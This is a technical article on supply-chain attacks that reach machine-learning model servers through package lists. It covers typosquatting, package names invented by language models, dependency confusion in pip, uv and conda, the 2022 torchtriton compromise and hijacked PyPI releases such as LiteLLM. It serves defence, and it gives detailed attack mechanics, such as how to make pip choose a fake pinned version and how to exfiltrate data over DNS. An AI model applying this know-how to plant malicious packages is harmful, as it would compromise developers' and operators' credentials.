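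Scanners for malicious models can also miss a hostile package list. Tools such as picklescan search weight files for instructions that a harmless model wouldn't need. They don't examine the package list, and they would find no such instructions there if they did, because it contains only names, addresses and options. To find the malicious code, a scanner would have to inspect the listed packages.

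A scanner that does read the list also has to interpret it exactly as pip does. pip's developers warn that the full format is meant only for pip. Pipenv, another Python installer, had its own code for reading requirements files. Yahoo's security team (2022) reported that an attacker could hide an `--index-url` option in a file and so get malicious code onto the machine of anyone who installed from it with Pipenv. A scanner with its own parser could make the opposite mistake and overlook a line that pip acts on.

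The malicious code also doesn't have to be in the model's folder during review. A reviewer can record the hash of a weights file and later confirm that the server loads the same file. But if the list points to a Git branch, a remote requirements file or the attacker's index, the code can change while every file in the folder stays the same. Hashes in the list don't solve this if the attacker wrote them. The attacker's server could also send the reviewer a clean package and the production servers a malicious one.

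A pickle can download code too, but the file then has to contain download instructions, which look out of place among weights, whereas a Git address is ordinary in a requirements file. The attacker can also restore the clean version at that address after the attack, so an investigator who has only the model's folder may find nothing wrong.

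## How does an installer end up with the wrong package?

An honest model author can still publish a package list that installs malicious code. The author may misspell a package's name or copy a name that a language model invented. Or the name may be correct, but another index offers a different package under the same name. In each case, the attacker needs only an account on a public index such as PyPI, not access to the model or the genuine package.

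### Names that are almost right

Typosquatting is publishing a malicious package under a name that resembles a trusted one. If an author writes `scikit-lern` instead of `scikit-learn` and an attacker has registered the misspelled name, pip installs the attacker's package without a warning. If nobody has registered it, the installation fails and the author corrects the list.

Some variations, such as replacing a hyphen with an underscore, don't give the attacker a new name, because installers convert names to a standard form before comparing them. Astral's *Compatibility with pip and pip-tools* shows that the installer uv treats `docstring_parser` and `docstring-parser` as the same package. The attacker has to change letters or words instead. Authors can also list the wrong name without misspelling it. For example, programs import scikit-learn as `sklearn`, so someone who writes a package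 list from the import statements can list `sklearn` by mistake.

Pinning an exact version doesn't protect against a misspelled package name, because an attacker who owns that name can publish any version under it, including the pinned one. The fake package can also declare the genuine one as a dependency, so the author's program may still work normally.

MLflow's automatic lists are fairly unlikely to name the wrong package, because they come from packages the model has imported. Handwritten entries are riskier because an author can mistype a name, and automatic installation then passes that error to every operator who serves the model.

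### Names that language models invent

Language models that write code sometimes use packages that don't exist. An attacker can register a package under one of those names and wait for someone to install it.

The main study of package names that models make up is *We Have a Package for You!* (2025) by Spracklen and colleagues. They had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from prompts based on Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages. They then compared the package names in the samples with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm, the public index for JavaScript. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% referred to packages that didn't exist, including more than 205,000 different names. The share of made-up names averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

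A name is most useful to an attacker if a model keeps inventing it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. The models repeated 43% of the names every time and never repeated 39%. An attacker could therefore find good candidates by asking a popular model ordinary questions. Only about 13% of the invented names were within a character or two of a real one, so a tool that looks for misspellings of popular package names would miss most of them.

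The study counted names, not installations, and the models it tested are now old. A follow-up, *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna et al., 2025), found that models with higher scores on a coding benchmark invented fewer packages, which suggests that today's much stronger models do better. A coding agent that tests its own work should also notice when a package doesn't exist, but it may not notice once an attacker has registered the name, because the installation then succeeds.

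### The right name on the wrong index

In dependency confusion, the author correctly names a package from a private or secondary index, but an attacker publishes another package under the same name on a public index.

The security researcher Alex Birsan made the attack widely known in February 2021. In the second half of 2020, according to SecurityWeek, Birsan found hundreds of JavaScript package names that nobody had claimed on npm and uploaded his own code under them. More than 35 organizations, most with over 1,000 employees, were vulnerable across the package systems he tested. Apple, Shopify and PayPal each paid him $30,000, and Willison (2021) put his total rewards at over $130,000.

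About 75% of the callbacks, the messages that reached Birsan when his code ran, came from npm packages, mostly because internal JavaScript names were easier to find. Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* quotes his warning that Python and Ruby may be just as susceptible. He had found internal Ruby names for only eight organizations, and four of those were vulnerable. Eight is too few to estimate a rate, but the result gives no reason to think Python users are safer.

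Others copied the method within weeks. Pixel Envy's *After a Report Last Month, Dependency Confusion Remains a Significant Vulnerability* relays two findings by Sonatype, a software security company. The first was a set of malicious packages aimed at Amazon, Zillow, Lyft and Slack. A day later, someone flooded PyPI and npm with nearly 5,000 packages using the same method, apparently to draw attention to the problem and collect rewards.

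### How pip chooses between 2.0 and 99.0

Suppose a company keeps version 2.0 of an internal package, `acme-features`, on a private index. One of its models needs the package, and an operator installs it like this:

```
pip install --extra-index-url <private index> acme-features
```

An attacker has published version 99.0 of a different `acme-features` on PyPI. pip's *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)* describes how pip picks a file:

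1. pip collects the places to look. PyPI is there by default, and the option adds the private index.
2. It fetches the page for `acme-features` from each index and extracts the links to package files. It finds 2.0 on one page and 99.0 on the other.
3. It discards files that can't work, such as those for another operating system or Python version. Both files pass.
4. It combines the remaining files into one list and removes any that don't meet the version conditions. The command sets no conditions, so both stay.
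5. It ranks the files and takes the best one.

In a recent copy of pip, the code for the last step compares six properties in a fixed order. A later property matters only if all the earlier ones are equal.

| Property, in order of importance | Private index | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a hash that the user supplied | No hash supplied | No hash supplied |
| Withdrawn by its publisher | No | No |
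| Is a wheel, if the user asked pip to prefer wheels | Not asked | Not asked |
| Version | 2.0 | **99.0** |
| Fit with the machine | Not compared | Not compared |
| Build number in the file name | Not compared | Not compared |

pip installs 99.0. The index that a file came from isn't one of the six properties, so an operator can't solve the problem by listing the private index first. The attacker doesn't need to know the company's current version either, since 99.0 will beat almost any real one.

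The same thing can happen without an attacker. If a stranger happens to publish a package with the same name as an internal package and a higher version number, pip will install the stranger's package.

### When an exact pin helps

If the list says `acme-features==2.0`, pip removes version 99.0 in the fourth step and installs the company's package. An exact pin therefore stops the usual form of the attack, in which the attacker publishes only a very high version.

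Pinning version 2.0 doesn't stop an attacker who publishes a fake 2.0. pip now has two files with the same version, and according to its documentation, it assumes any source is acceptable, "as otherwise the versions would differ". pip then ranks the files by the last two properties, both of which the attacker can influence. A wheel made for the operator's type of machine ranks above a general-purpose wheel, and any wheel that works on the machine ranks above a source distribution. An attacker who knows the pinned version can therefore reliably get pip to choose the fake.

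An attacker may find it hard to guess which version of a package a company uses internally. But anyone who can read a model's requirements file can see both the package's name and its version, so an attacker with access to a shared model can learn exactly what to publish.

A pin also covers only the package it names. If `acme-features` needs a second internal package, `acme-utils`, and doesn't pin it, the installer will still choose version 99.0 of `acme-utils` from PyPI. Recording the genuine file's hash protects better than recording its version, because a fake 2.0 would have a different hash.

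### uv and conda put the sources in order

uv avoids the problem in the example by checking indexes one at a time. Astral's *Package indexes* explains that uv, by default, stops at the first index that has the package and considers only the versions there. The default index, normally PyPI, always comes last. uv therefore finds `acme-features` on the private index and installs 2.0, whatever the attacker has published on PyPI.

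Two other settings relax this rule. With `unsafe-first-match`, uv moves on to the next index if the first one has the package but no suitable version. With `unsafe-best-match`, it combines the versions from all indexes, much as pip does.

Conda offers a similar choice for its channels, which play a similar role to indexes. With strict channel priority, conda ignores a package in a lower-priority channel if a higher-priority channel has a package with the same name. With flexible priority, the default, it prefers the higher-priority channel but can use a lower one when it can't otherwise satisfy the requirements. With channel priority disabled, the version number takes precedence over the channel.

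The table shows what each rule does when the private source has version 2.0 of a package and the public source has version 99.0. For conda, the private channel is higher on the list.

| Installer and setting | Any version allowed | Version 3.0 or later required |
|---|---|---|
| pip | Public 99.0 | Public 99.0 |
| uv, default | Private 2.0 | Installation fails |
| uv, `unsafe-first-match` | Private 2.0 | Public 99.0 |
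| uv, `unsafe-best-match` | Public 99.0 | Public 99.0 |
| conda, strict | Private 2.0 | Installation fails |
| conda, flexible (default) | Private 2.0 | Public 99.0 |
| conda, disabled | Public 99.0 | Public 99.0 |

Conda's rule does little for most MLflow models, because pip installs most of their packages even when the operator uses conda.

uv's default has gaps too. If the private index reports that it doesn't have a package, uv always continues to the next index, and no setting changes that. Deleting an old internal package can therefore expose anyone who still has it on a list. If the index refuses access instead, uv stops, which is the safer outcome. But some private indexes, including GitLab's, forward requests without a password to a public index. uv tries without a password first, so it could receive PyPI's package through the private index's address. Setting `authenticate = "always"`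 for that index makes uv log in first.

An operator who switches from pip to uv also has to configure the indexes again because, according to Astral, uv doesn't read pip's configuration files or environment variables. Until then, uv may look for internal packages only on PyPI.

The more precise option in uv is to tie a package to one index by name. Adding `explicit = true` to the index's entry then stops uv from taking any other package from it. But these settings belong in a project's pyproject.toml, so a model that comes with only a requirements file can't include them.

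### PEP 708 would have made installers stop and ask

In *PEP 708*, a formal proposal for Python packaging, Stufft (2023) argued that an installer should stop with an error when several indexes offer the same package name, unless it has evidence that the packages belong to one project.

The proposal allowed two kinds of evidence. The operator of an index could declare that a package there "tracks" a project on another index, as a mirror would. Or a project's owner could list every index where the project is published, and installers would accept the list only if those indexes all agreed. In the example, the attacker could claim on PyPI that the private index held the same project, but the private index would not confirm this, so pip would stop.

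Stufft had considered ordering the indexes, as uv does, but rejected the idea. Python's developers had spent more than 15 years telling users that the order meant nothing. pip also reads index addresses from several places, including configuration files and environment variables, so the order may not be what the user wants. Stufft pointed out that when the order is wrong, the user gets the wrong package without any warning. If the installer stops with an error instead, the user at least knows that something needs attention, although an attacker can then break installations just by registering a name.

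PEP 708 was provisionally accepted, but final acceptance required working versions in PyPI, at least one other index and pip. Only PyPI built one, and project owners mostly misunderstood the new field it added. A PyPI administrator counted 880 entries in that field, of which 813 pointed to a project's source code and only 13 to an index. Seven of those 13 came from one user, and most of the others were broken links.

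Moore (2026) concluded in *Proposal*, a discussion on Python's forum, that the unused standard, PEP 708, was holding up other work on dependency confusion. Fiedler (2026) asked for a timeline in the same discussion on April 16, and Moore, who had the authority to decide, formally rejected the standard soon afterward. One participant objected that ordering is no real substitute because every affected user has to configure it. The same participant said that index operators had no reason to publish the evidence until installers used it, and vice versa.

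According to Moore, pip's developers plan to add index priority. This feature would protect the operator in the example if the private index ranked first, but it would not address Stufft's objections.

### Registering the name first

A company can also register its internal names on PyPI before an attacker does. If the company publishes an empty `acme-features` at version 0.0, pip still selects the private 2.0 under its existing rule, and no stranger can upload 99.0. PyTorch's developers had not registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, which made the December 2022 attack possible.

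Stufft recommended that project owners consider this, but noted that it isn't always possible. Someone may already have the name, it may be too generic, or the index's rules may forbid registering names just to reserve them. The company must keep control of the placeholder for as long as anyone uses the internal package. If an attacker takes over the PyPI account, or the company gives up the name, an attacker could once again publish a version 99.0.

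Operators who serve other people's models have little control over registration. They can check whether PyPI has a package under each private name on the list, but the answer could change the next day.

### MLflow can turn uv's safe choice into pip's unsafe one

An MLflow model can carry this problem from its author to an operator. In its source code as of July 18, 2026, MLflow still copies private indexes from an author's uv lockfile into the model's requirements as `--extra-index-url` lines. For the example package, the result would look like this:

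```
--extra-index-url <private index>
acme-features==2.0
```

On the author's machine, uv's default rule gave the private index precedence, so `acme-features` came from there. The requirements file records where the author's packages came from, but not that rule. By default, MLflow installs the packages listed in the file with pip, which combines the private index with PyPI.

Requiring an exact version limits the damage, since the installer would ignore a fake version 99.0. An attacker would need to publish a fake 2.0, and could find the name and version to use in the requirements file.

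An operator outside the author's company may be worse off than one inside it. According to Astral, uv never stores passwords in its lockfile, so the index address that MLflow copies from the lockfile shouldn't contain one. If the private index refuses the outsider's request, pip can continue with the other indexes, because it treats an index page it couldn't fetch as empty. The fake 2.0 on PyPI is then the only candidate. If nobody has published a fake, the installation fails, and the operator at least learns that a package is missing.

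Using MLflow's `uv` setting would restore the order, since uv checks extra indexes before PyPI and stops if one refuses access. But it also gives the author's index priority for every other package on the list. With pip, that index would have to offer a higher version or win a tie to replace a package from PyPI, while with uv any suitable version is enough. Using uv is reasonable if the operator trusts whoever runs the index, but a poor choice if the address came from an unfamiliar model.

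Another MLflow setting, `MLFLOW_LOCK_MODEL_DEPENDENCIES`, may drop the private index's address from the requirements list. With this setting on, MLflow uses uv to work out exact versions for the whole list and write a new one. Astral says that uv leaves index addresses out of such output unless the user sets an option to include them, and MLflow's command doesn't include that option. MLflow keeps the original lines only as comments, which pip ignores. If the original list included an `--extra-index-url` line, pip would then look for `acme-features` only on the indexes that the operator had configured, by default just PyPI.

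MLflow labels its uv support experimental, so this behavior may change. Until it does, an operator who finds an `--extra-index-url` line in a model's list should check which packages need that index before installing anything.

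## What happened in the torchtriton compromise of December 2022?

In the last week of 2022, people who installed a test version of PyTorch on Linux also received a malicious package that an attacker had uploaded to PyPI. The attacker used dependency confusion, imitating a package called torchtriton, and didn't break into PyTorch's accounts or servers.

### Six days in December

Besides stable releases, PyTorch's developers publish nightly builds, which contain the newest code and are mostly for testing. In December 2022 the nightly builds for Linux depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's own build of a compiler for deep-learning operations. The developers hosted it on their own package index and not on PyPI, because of PyPI's limits on file size according to adamcysec, in *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*. People installed the nightly build with a command like this one:

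```
pip3 install --pre torch torchvision torchaudio --extra-index-url <PyTorch's nightly index>
```

pip therefore looked for torchtriton on both indexes. Nobody owned the name on PyPI until the attacker registered it and uploaded a copy of the real package with one extra program inside.

PyTorch (2022) announced on December 31 that pip had installed this copy with Linux nightly builds between December 25 and December 30. Stable releases were unaffected. Some of the other times below come from Ducklin's *PyTorch*, an analysis for the security company Sophos; SC Media's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency*; and a PyTorch forum thread, *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*.

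| Date and time (GMT) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 21 | Someone registers h4ck.cfd, the domain that later receives the stolen data | Ducklin |
| December 25 | The affected period begins | PyTorch |
| December 29 | The uploader reports the problem to Facebook, by their own account | SC Media |
| December 30, 08:38 | An empty torchtriton package is on PyPI | Ducklin |
| December 30, about 16:40 | PyTorch's developers learn of the malicious package | PyTorch |
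| December 30, 22:49 | A change to PyTorch's code removes the dependency | PyTorch's forum |
| December 31 | PyTorch warns its users | PyTorch |

### What the program took

The extra program was a compiled file named `triton`. According to PyTorch, it collected the machine's hostname and DNS servers, the username, the working directory and all environment variables. It also read the system's list of user accounts, the user's Git settings, the files in the `.ssh` folder and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It could upload only files under 99,999 bytes, which excludes most datasets and model weights but very few password or key files.

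The `.ssh` folder was probably the worst loss. It usually holds the private keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, and Ducklin notes that many developers leave some keys unencrypted so that scripts can connect without a password. The program also read `/etc/passwd`. Despite its name, that file doesn't contain passwords or their hashes, although some press reports listed password hashes among the stolen data.

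The program sent everything out through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. It cut the data into short pieces and looked up each piece as though it were the name of a server under h4ck.cfd. Whoever controlled that domain could choose which DNS server received the lookups, and so collect the pieces. Networks that strictly filter web traffic sometimes still let DNS lookups through.

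PyTorch described these queries as encrypted. Ducklin reverse-engineered the program and found that it contained the encryption key, which was the same for every victim. Anyone with a record of the queries and a copy of the program could therefore read the stolen files too.

The malicious program in torchtriton ran when Python imported the triton package, not during installation. PyTorch said that importing it "requires explicit code to do" and wasn't PyTorch's default behavior, so some people who installed the package had no data stolen.

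### How many people did it reach?

Reports differ on how many times torchtriton was downloaded. Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season* gives 2,386. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* gives more than 3,000, compared with about 1.5 million downloads of the main torch package in the same period. The counts may differ because they stopped at different times.

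None of these figures measures the number of victims. An automated test system that builds a new environment for every run can download the same package dozens of times, while a company's internal mirror can download it once and pass it to many machines. Not everyone who installed the package imported it. The number of machines that sent data is probably well below the number of downloads, but only the person who received the data could have counted those machines.

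But people who install nightly builds aren't typical users. One reason to try them that December was TorchDynamo, part of the new compiler planned for PyTorch 2.0. Torchtriton was included to support TorchDynamo, so someone who installed the nightly build to test the compiler was fairly likely to import triton. Ducklin points out that such users include professional developers, whose keys may give access to their employers' build and production servers.

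### Did PyPI take precedence, or did the higher version win?

PyTorch wrote that the attack worked because PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes. This contradicts pip's documented rule, under which no index has priority and pip installs the best matching version. Several other accounts, including Sonatype's *PyTorch Namespace (Dependency) Confusion Attack* and Protect AI's *Secure Your Python Projects with Dummies*, therefore say that the attacker used a higher version number than PyTorch's. There was a fake with a higher number, as Safety CLI's catalog entry *Torchtriton* lists two releases on PyPI, 2.0.0 and 3.0.0.

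But the higher version number doesn't fit what the nightly builds required. The best evidence comes from a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th* (ivan_z2000, 2023), who unpacked the December 30 build and found that it required `torchtriton==2.0.0+0d7e753227`. The part after the plus sign identifies a single build, and Anaconda's *torchtriton* lists a package with the same number on PyTorch's conda channel. pip would have rejected version 3.0.0 for that requirement.

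According to the discussion, the malicious file was also on PyPI under the exact pinned version number, including the suffix, and 3.0.0 was an empty package. Safety CLI's "2.0.0" is presumably the same malicious release without the suffix. Safety CLI dates 3.0.0 to December 30, so that version can't have caused installations on Christmas Day. LinuxSecurity names 3.0.0 as the version that ran the malicious program, which is hard to reconcile with either the date or the pin.

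| | 2.0.0+0d7e753227 | 3.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents, according to the Hacker News discussion | Malicious program | Empty |
| Date | Probably by December 25 | December 30 |
| Meets the nightly build's requirement? | Yes | No |

So the attacker most likely copied the version number, as in the example of the fake 2.0 in the previous section. Both indexes would then have offered the same version, and pip would have had to break the tie. It may have chosen the attacker's file because the file's label fitted the machine better, or because the order of the indexes mattered after all. In a report to pip's developers, *pip install installing from extra-index-url first*, theherk (2016) wrote that pinning a version made pip follow the order of the indexes. In the nightly command, PyPI was the main index and PyTorch's was the extra one, so following that order would have favored PyPI. The report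 is weak evidence, though, because in 2020 pip's developers replaced much of the code that chooses versions.

PyTorch's wording is therefore a poor description of how pip works, although it fairly describes what happened to PyTorch's users. The distinction matters for defense because maintainers who believed the higher-version account might think an exact pin was enough, even though these builds had one.

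The pin also affects when the danger ended. Ducklin wrote that nobody who installed torchtriton from PyPI after 08:38 on December 30 would have received the malware, because an empty package had replaced it. This is true for someone who asked for the newest version, but pip would have ignored the empty 3.0.0 when installing a nightly build that required the older version. Commenters on Hacker News could still see the malicious release on PyPI after PyTorch's announcement.

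### The uploader's explanation

The uploader said they were a security researcher. The package's PyPI description said that the package was not the real torchtriton and was there "to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities". In a notice on h4ck.cfd, the uploader said much the same and promised to delete the data after identifying and telling the affected companies.

In a statement to the news site BleepingComputer that SC Media reprints, the uploader apologized and said they had deleted everything. They said they had reported the flaw to Facebook on December 29, offered to hand over the PyPI package, and reported the flaw to other affected companies through their bug-bounty programs. They said they had collected so much because in earlier research a hostname, username and working directory had often not been enough to identify a victim.

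Some security specialists accepted at least part of this. Yotam Perkal of the security company Rezilion told SC Media that the case was not malicious, since the researcher had reported the problem before it became public, but that it crossed the ethical limits of research. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* reports that some experts called PyTorch's warning a false alarm. The report to Facebook may also have gone to the wrong organization. Pernet (2023), in *Machine-Learning Python package compromised in supply chain attack*, points out that the Linux Foundation, not Facebook's parent company Meta, was by then responsible for PyTorch. That could explain why PyTorch's developers heard nothing until the following afternoon.

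The empty package adds a little support to the uploader's story. Ducklin attributes the package to PyTorch, but it was on PyPI about eight hours before PyTorch's developers say they learned of the attack, and Safety CLI's entry for it contains the uploader's description. The uploader probably published it. If so, they had begun to back out before the public warning, though they left the malicious release available.

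The main reason for doubt is that the program copied private keys and personal files, while the notice on the domain mentioned only "metadata" such as the hostname. Needing to identify a company could explain reading a Git configuration, which often contains a work email address, but not reading SSH keys. Tzachi Zornstain of Checkmarx said that taking the keys was "not acceptable behavior for a security researcher". The program also hid its purpose. ReversingLabs quotes BleepingComputer's finding that it was obfuscated and used known tricks to avoid running in virtual machines, where analysts usually examine malware.

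The reports to companies make it plausible that the uploader wanted bug bounties and not the keys themselves. However, nobody outside could confirm the deletion, and deleting one copy would not erase lookups that other people had recorded in transit. Wiz therefore advised anyone affected to replace their keys and other secrets, whatever the uploader had intended.

### How PyTorch repaired it

PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered the new name on PyPI with a dummy package, which adamcysec says was version 0.0.1. They also asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious release and give them the old name.

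The developers then withdrew the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton, but missed some at first. A commenter in ivan_z2000's discussion could still download the December 30 build for machines without a GPU. A PyTorch maintainer replied that they would remove those builds too, and that the risk was small because this version installed torchtriton only if the user asked for the optional `dynamo` feature.

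Users had to uninstall torchtriton and PyTorch's nightly packages, then empty pip's cache, where pip keeps downloaded files for reuse. Companies with their own mirror of PyPI had to clear the mirror too. PyTorch supplied a command that looks for the malicious file, but an operator can't use it to check a container that has already been deleted. Removing the file also doesn't make stolen keys safe again.

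Other projects have since registered names in advance. The *fbtriton* package on PyPI is a placeholder for Meta's version of Triton, and according to its description, real releases will follow under the same name.

### What if a model had required the nightly build?

No model's package list played a part in the attack as PyTorch described it. The victims had chosen to install a nightly build. But a model author who trained with one that week could have passed the same choice on to every operator, with a requirements file like this invented one:

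```
--pre
--extra-index-url <PyTorch's nightly index>
torch==2.0.0.dev20221230
```

Every line in this file is legitimate. The index belongs to PyTorch, and the only package it lists has an exact version. A serving tool that installed the file on December 30 could still have fetched the malicious torchtriton, because the nightly build required it.

Protect AI advises developers to look for `--extra-index-url` in their requirements files and check that each package from the extra index also has a placeholder on PyPI. In this file, that check would cover only torch, which PyTorch already publishes on PyPI. The unclaimed name, torchtriton, was a dependency of torch, so a useful check has to include transitive dependencies. A recorded hash of the genuine torchtriton file would have excluded the malicious copy.

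The program would have stolen different data from a model server. A container often has no SSH keys and an almost empty home directory, but its environment variables may include credentials for cloud storage or a database. The program would have taken the credentials if the model used PyTorch's new compiler or otherwise imported triton.

Sonatype observed that attackers had generally used dependency confusion to get into a single organization, and that it had not seen the method used against all of a package's users before. Anyone who adds a secondary index depends on its owner to have claimed every package name on it. The repair could also cause trouble for operators, because once PyTorch had withdrawn the affected builds, a model that required one of them could no longer be installed from its own list of requirements.

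## Which malicious packages have been aimed at people who build and serve models?

Since late 2024, attackers have repeatedly used PyPI to target people who build and serve models. Some published new packages with AI-related names, which affect only people who install a package by that name. Others published malicious versions of genuine packages, known as hijacked releases, which can reach anyone whose installer takes the newest version. Hijacked releases are the bigger problem for automatic installation, because pip can install one even when every package a model declares is genuine and correctly spelled.

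| Package and date | How the attacker published it | When its code ran | What it took | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ultralytics, four releases, December 4–7, 2024 | Through the project's build system, then with a leaked token | When a program used the library | Computing power, to mine cryptocurrency | About 12 hours for the first release | Not known |
| deepseeek and deepseekai, January 29, 2025 | As new packages | When the user typed the package's command | Environment variables, details of the machine | Under an hour | 222 |
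| Three Alibaba-themed packages, May 19, 2025 | As new packages | At import, from a pickled model | Username, network address, Git settings | Under 24 hours | About 1,600 |
| litellm 1.82.7, March 24, 2026 | With a stolen upload token | When a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server | Keys, passwords, cloud and Kubernetes credentials | About 2½ hours | Over 119,000, with 1.82.8 |
| litellm 1.82.8, March 24, 2026 | With the same token | At every Python start | The same | About 2½ hours | Counted with 1.82.7 |
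| litellm 1.107.0, October 21, 2026 | Through LiteLLM's own release system | At every Python start | The same kinds of secrets, plus browser passwords and AI providers' keys | About 1¾ hours | About 49,000 |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, November 17, 2026 | As two releases, 33 minutes apart | At every Python start | Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions secrets | About 45 minutes | No count, but about 190,000 in a normal month |

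### New packages with names that suggest AI

In January 2025, while the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were in the news, someone uploaded `deepseeek` and `deepseekai` to PyPI. The security company Positive Technologies found them and reported them the same day. Both packages collected environment variables, but only when a user typed the package's name as a command. Installing one of them through a serving tool would probably have done no harm, since nobody types that command on a model server.

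The three packages of May 2025 were presented as a software kit for Alibaba's AI services. ReversingLabs, which discovered them, found that they contained almost no working features. Importing one loaded a PyTorch model stored inside the package, and the model's pickle held the malicious code. A scanner that reads only a package's Python files could miss that code.

Another malicious package with an AI-themed name, nebulallm, followed in October 2026. All of these attacks depend on a person or a coding tool choosing the wrong name. Serving tools don't choose names, so they would install such a package only if the model's list already included it or another package required it.

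### Ultralytics: one attack through the build system, another with a leftover token

Ultralytics is a widely used library for detecting objects in images. The project built its releases with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running builds automatically. In December 2024 an attacker proposed a change to the project and hid commands in its branch name. The build system ran them, which let the attacker tamper with files that the next release used. According to PyPI's analysis, the attacker then published a second pair of malicious releases with an old PyPI token that the maintainers hadn't revoked.

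The malicious releases mined cryptocurrency, and the processor load made them easy to notice. The 2026 attacks stole credentials instead, which leaves fewer signs.

### LiteLLM in March 2026: a security scanner gave away the upload token

LiteLLM lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface. It can also run as a proxy, a server that holds an organization's keys for those models and forwards requests to them. A machine running the proxy is therefore a good target for attackers who want to steal keys.

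Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a tool that scans software for known flaws. On March 19, 2026, a group known as TeamPCP changed version labels in the repository of Trivy's GitHub action to point to malicious code. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning a version. The malicious code read LiteLLM's PyPI upload token from the build environment and sent it to the attackers.

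The token let the attackers upload packages directly to PyPI without LiteLLM's source code or release process. They uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the same date and starting time, and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to the same campaign. Three days later the campaign reached telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services.

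In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the attackers put their code in the file that runs the proxy. A program that used LiteLLM only to call models never imported that file, so it didn't run the code. Version 1.82.8 kept this code and added a file, `litellm_init.pth`, which ran whenever Python started.

The program searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, and installed a backdoor that checked for new instructions every five minutes. It also looked for a Kubernetes token. Kubernetes is a system for running containers on many machines, and many companies use it to serve models. If the program found a token, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and install the backdoor on every machine, so one infected model server could expose services unrelated to the model.

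A mistake by the attackers led to the discovery. The hook in 1.82.8 started another Python process, which ran the hook again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, found the file while investigating a frozen laptop. The code editor Cursor had launched a FutureSearch tool with `uvx`, a command that installs a Python program and runs it in one step, and the tool needed LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch's (2026) transcript, this happened at 10:58, six minutes after the upload.

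The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. Snyk counted 88 comments on the GitHub report from 73 accounts within 102 seconds. The attackers then closed the report from a maintainer's account. People continued the discussion in a second report and on Hacker News.

### How long were the March releases available?

LiteLLM's developers say the releases were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, and Willison (2026) repeats the download count. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads and 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks downloads during an investigation. Snyk's timeline puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload.

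PyPI's figure for how long the releases were available is the most credible, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and the other times it gives are consistent with it. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and Snyk records that McMahon opened the public report at 11:48. If the releases had been available for only 46 minutes, the quarantine would have begun by 11:38, before either report.

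The two download counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. FutureSearch's works out at about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780. LiteLLM's developers advise checking anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time they had deleted the releases. An operator should use that longer period, since checking a few extra builds takes little effort.

PyPI's staff compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute and concluded that 40–50% of installations were unpinned, so they took the latest version. The estimate is rough because, as with torchtriton, the number of downloads doesn't match the number of machines.

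Later estimates of the damage are much larger. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations and hundreds of thousands of automated build systems. The security company Corgea (2026) warned that these figures are easy to overinterpret, because the two releases are still the only confirmed malicious files. Any credentials that were exposed were also not necessarily stolen.

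### LiteLLM in October 2026: the genuine release system published the malware

After March, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release system. According to LiteLLM's announcement, they moved releases into a separate repository and adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts short-lived credentials from an approved build system instead of a permanent token. This eliminated the kind of token stolen in March, but seven months later attackers got in through the release system itself.

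Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describe the steps:

1. On May 27, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The developers noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.
2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the platform. The agents there needed to propose code changes, so the developers had given the platform a GitHub token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organization and had no restrictions.
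3. With the owner's access, the attacker added build scripts to internal repositories and used them to collect more secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release repository fetch its code from a malicious repository, but couldn't get the change approved. They then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions.
5. On October 21, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

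Step 5 would normally have been harder, because a release needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the developers had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers approve a release. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. They think the attacker used separate identities to avoid attention.

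The system then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 like any other release. A signature or publisher attestation can show which system produced a package, but here the attacker controlled that system.

The release reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. This was 4:40 a.m. in California but during working hours in Europe, when teams there were likely to be building and deploying software. LiteLLM's developers learned of it shortly before 13:00, and downloads stopped by 13:23. LiteLLM's Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the developers had to wake the people who could remove them.

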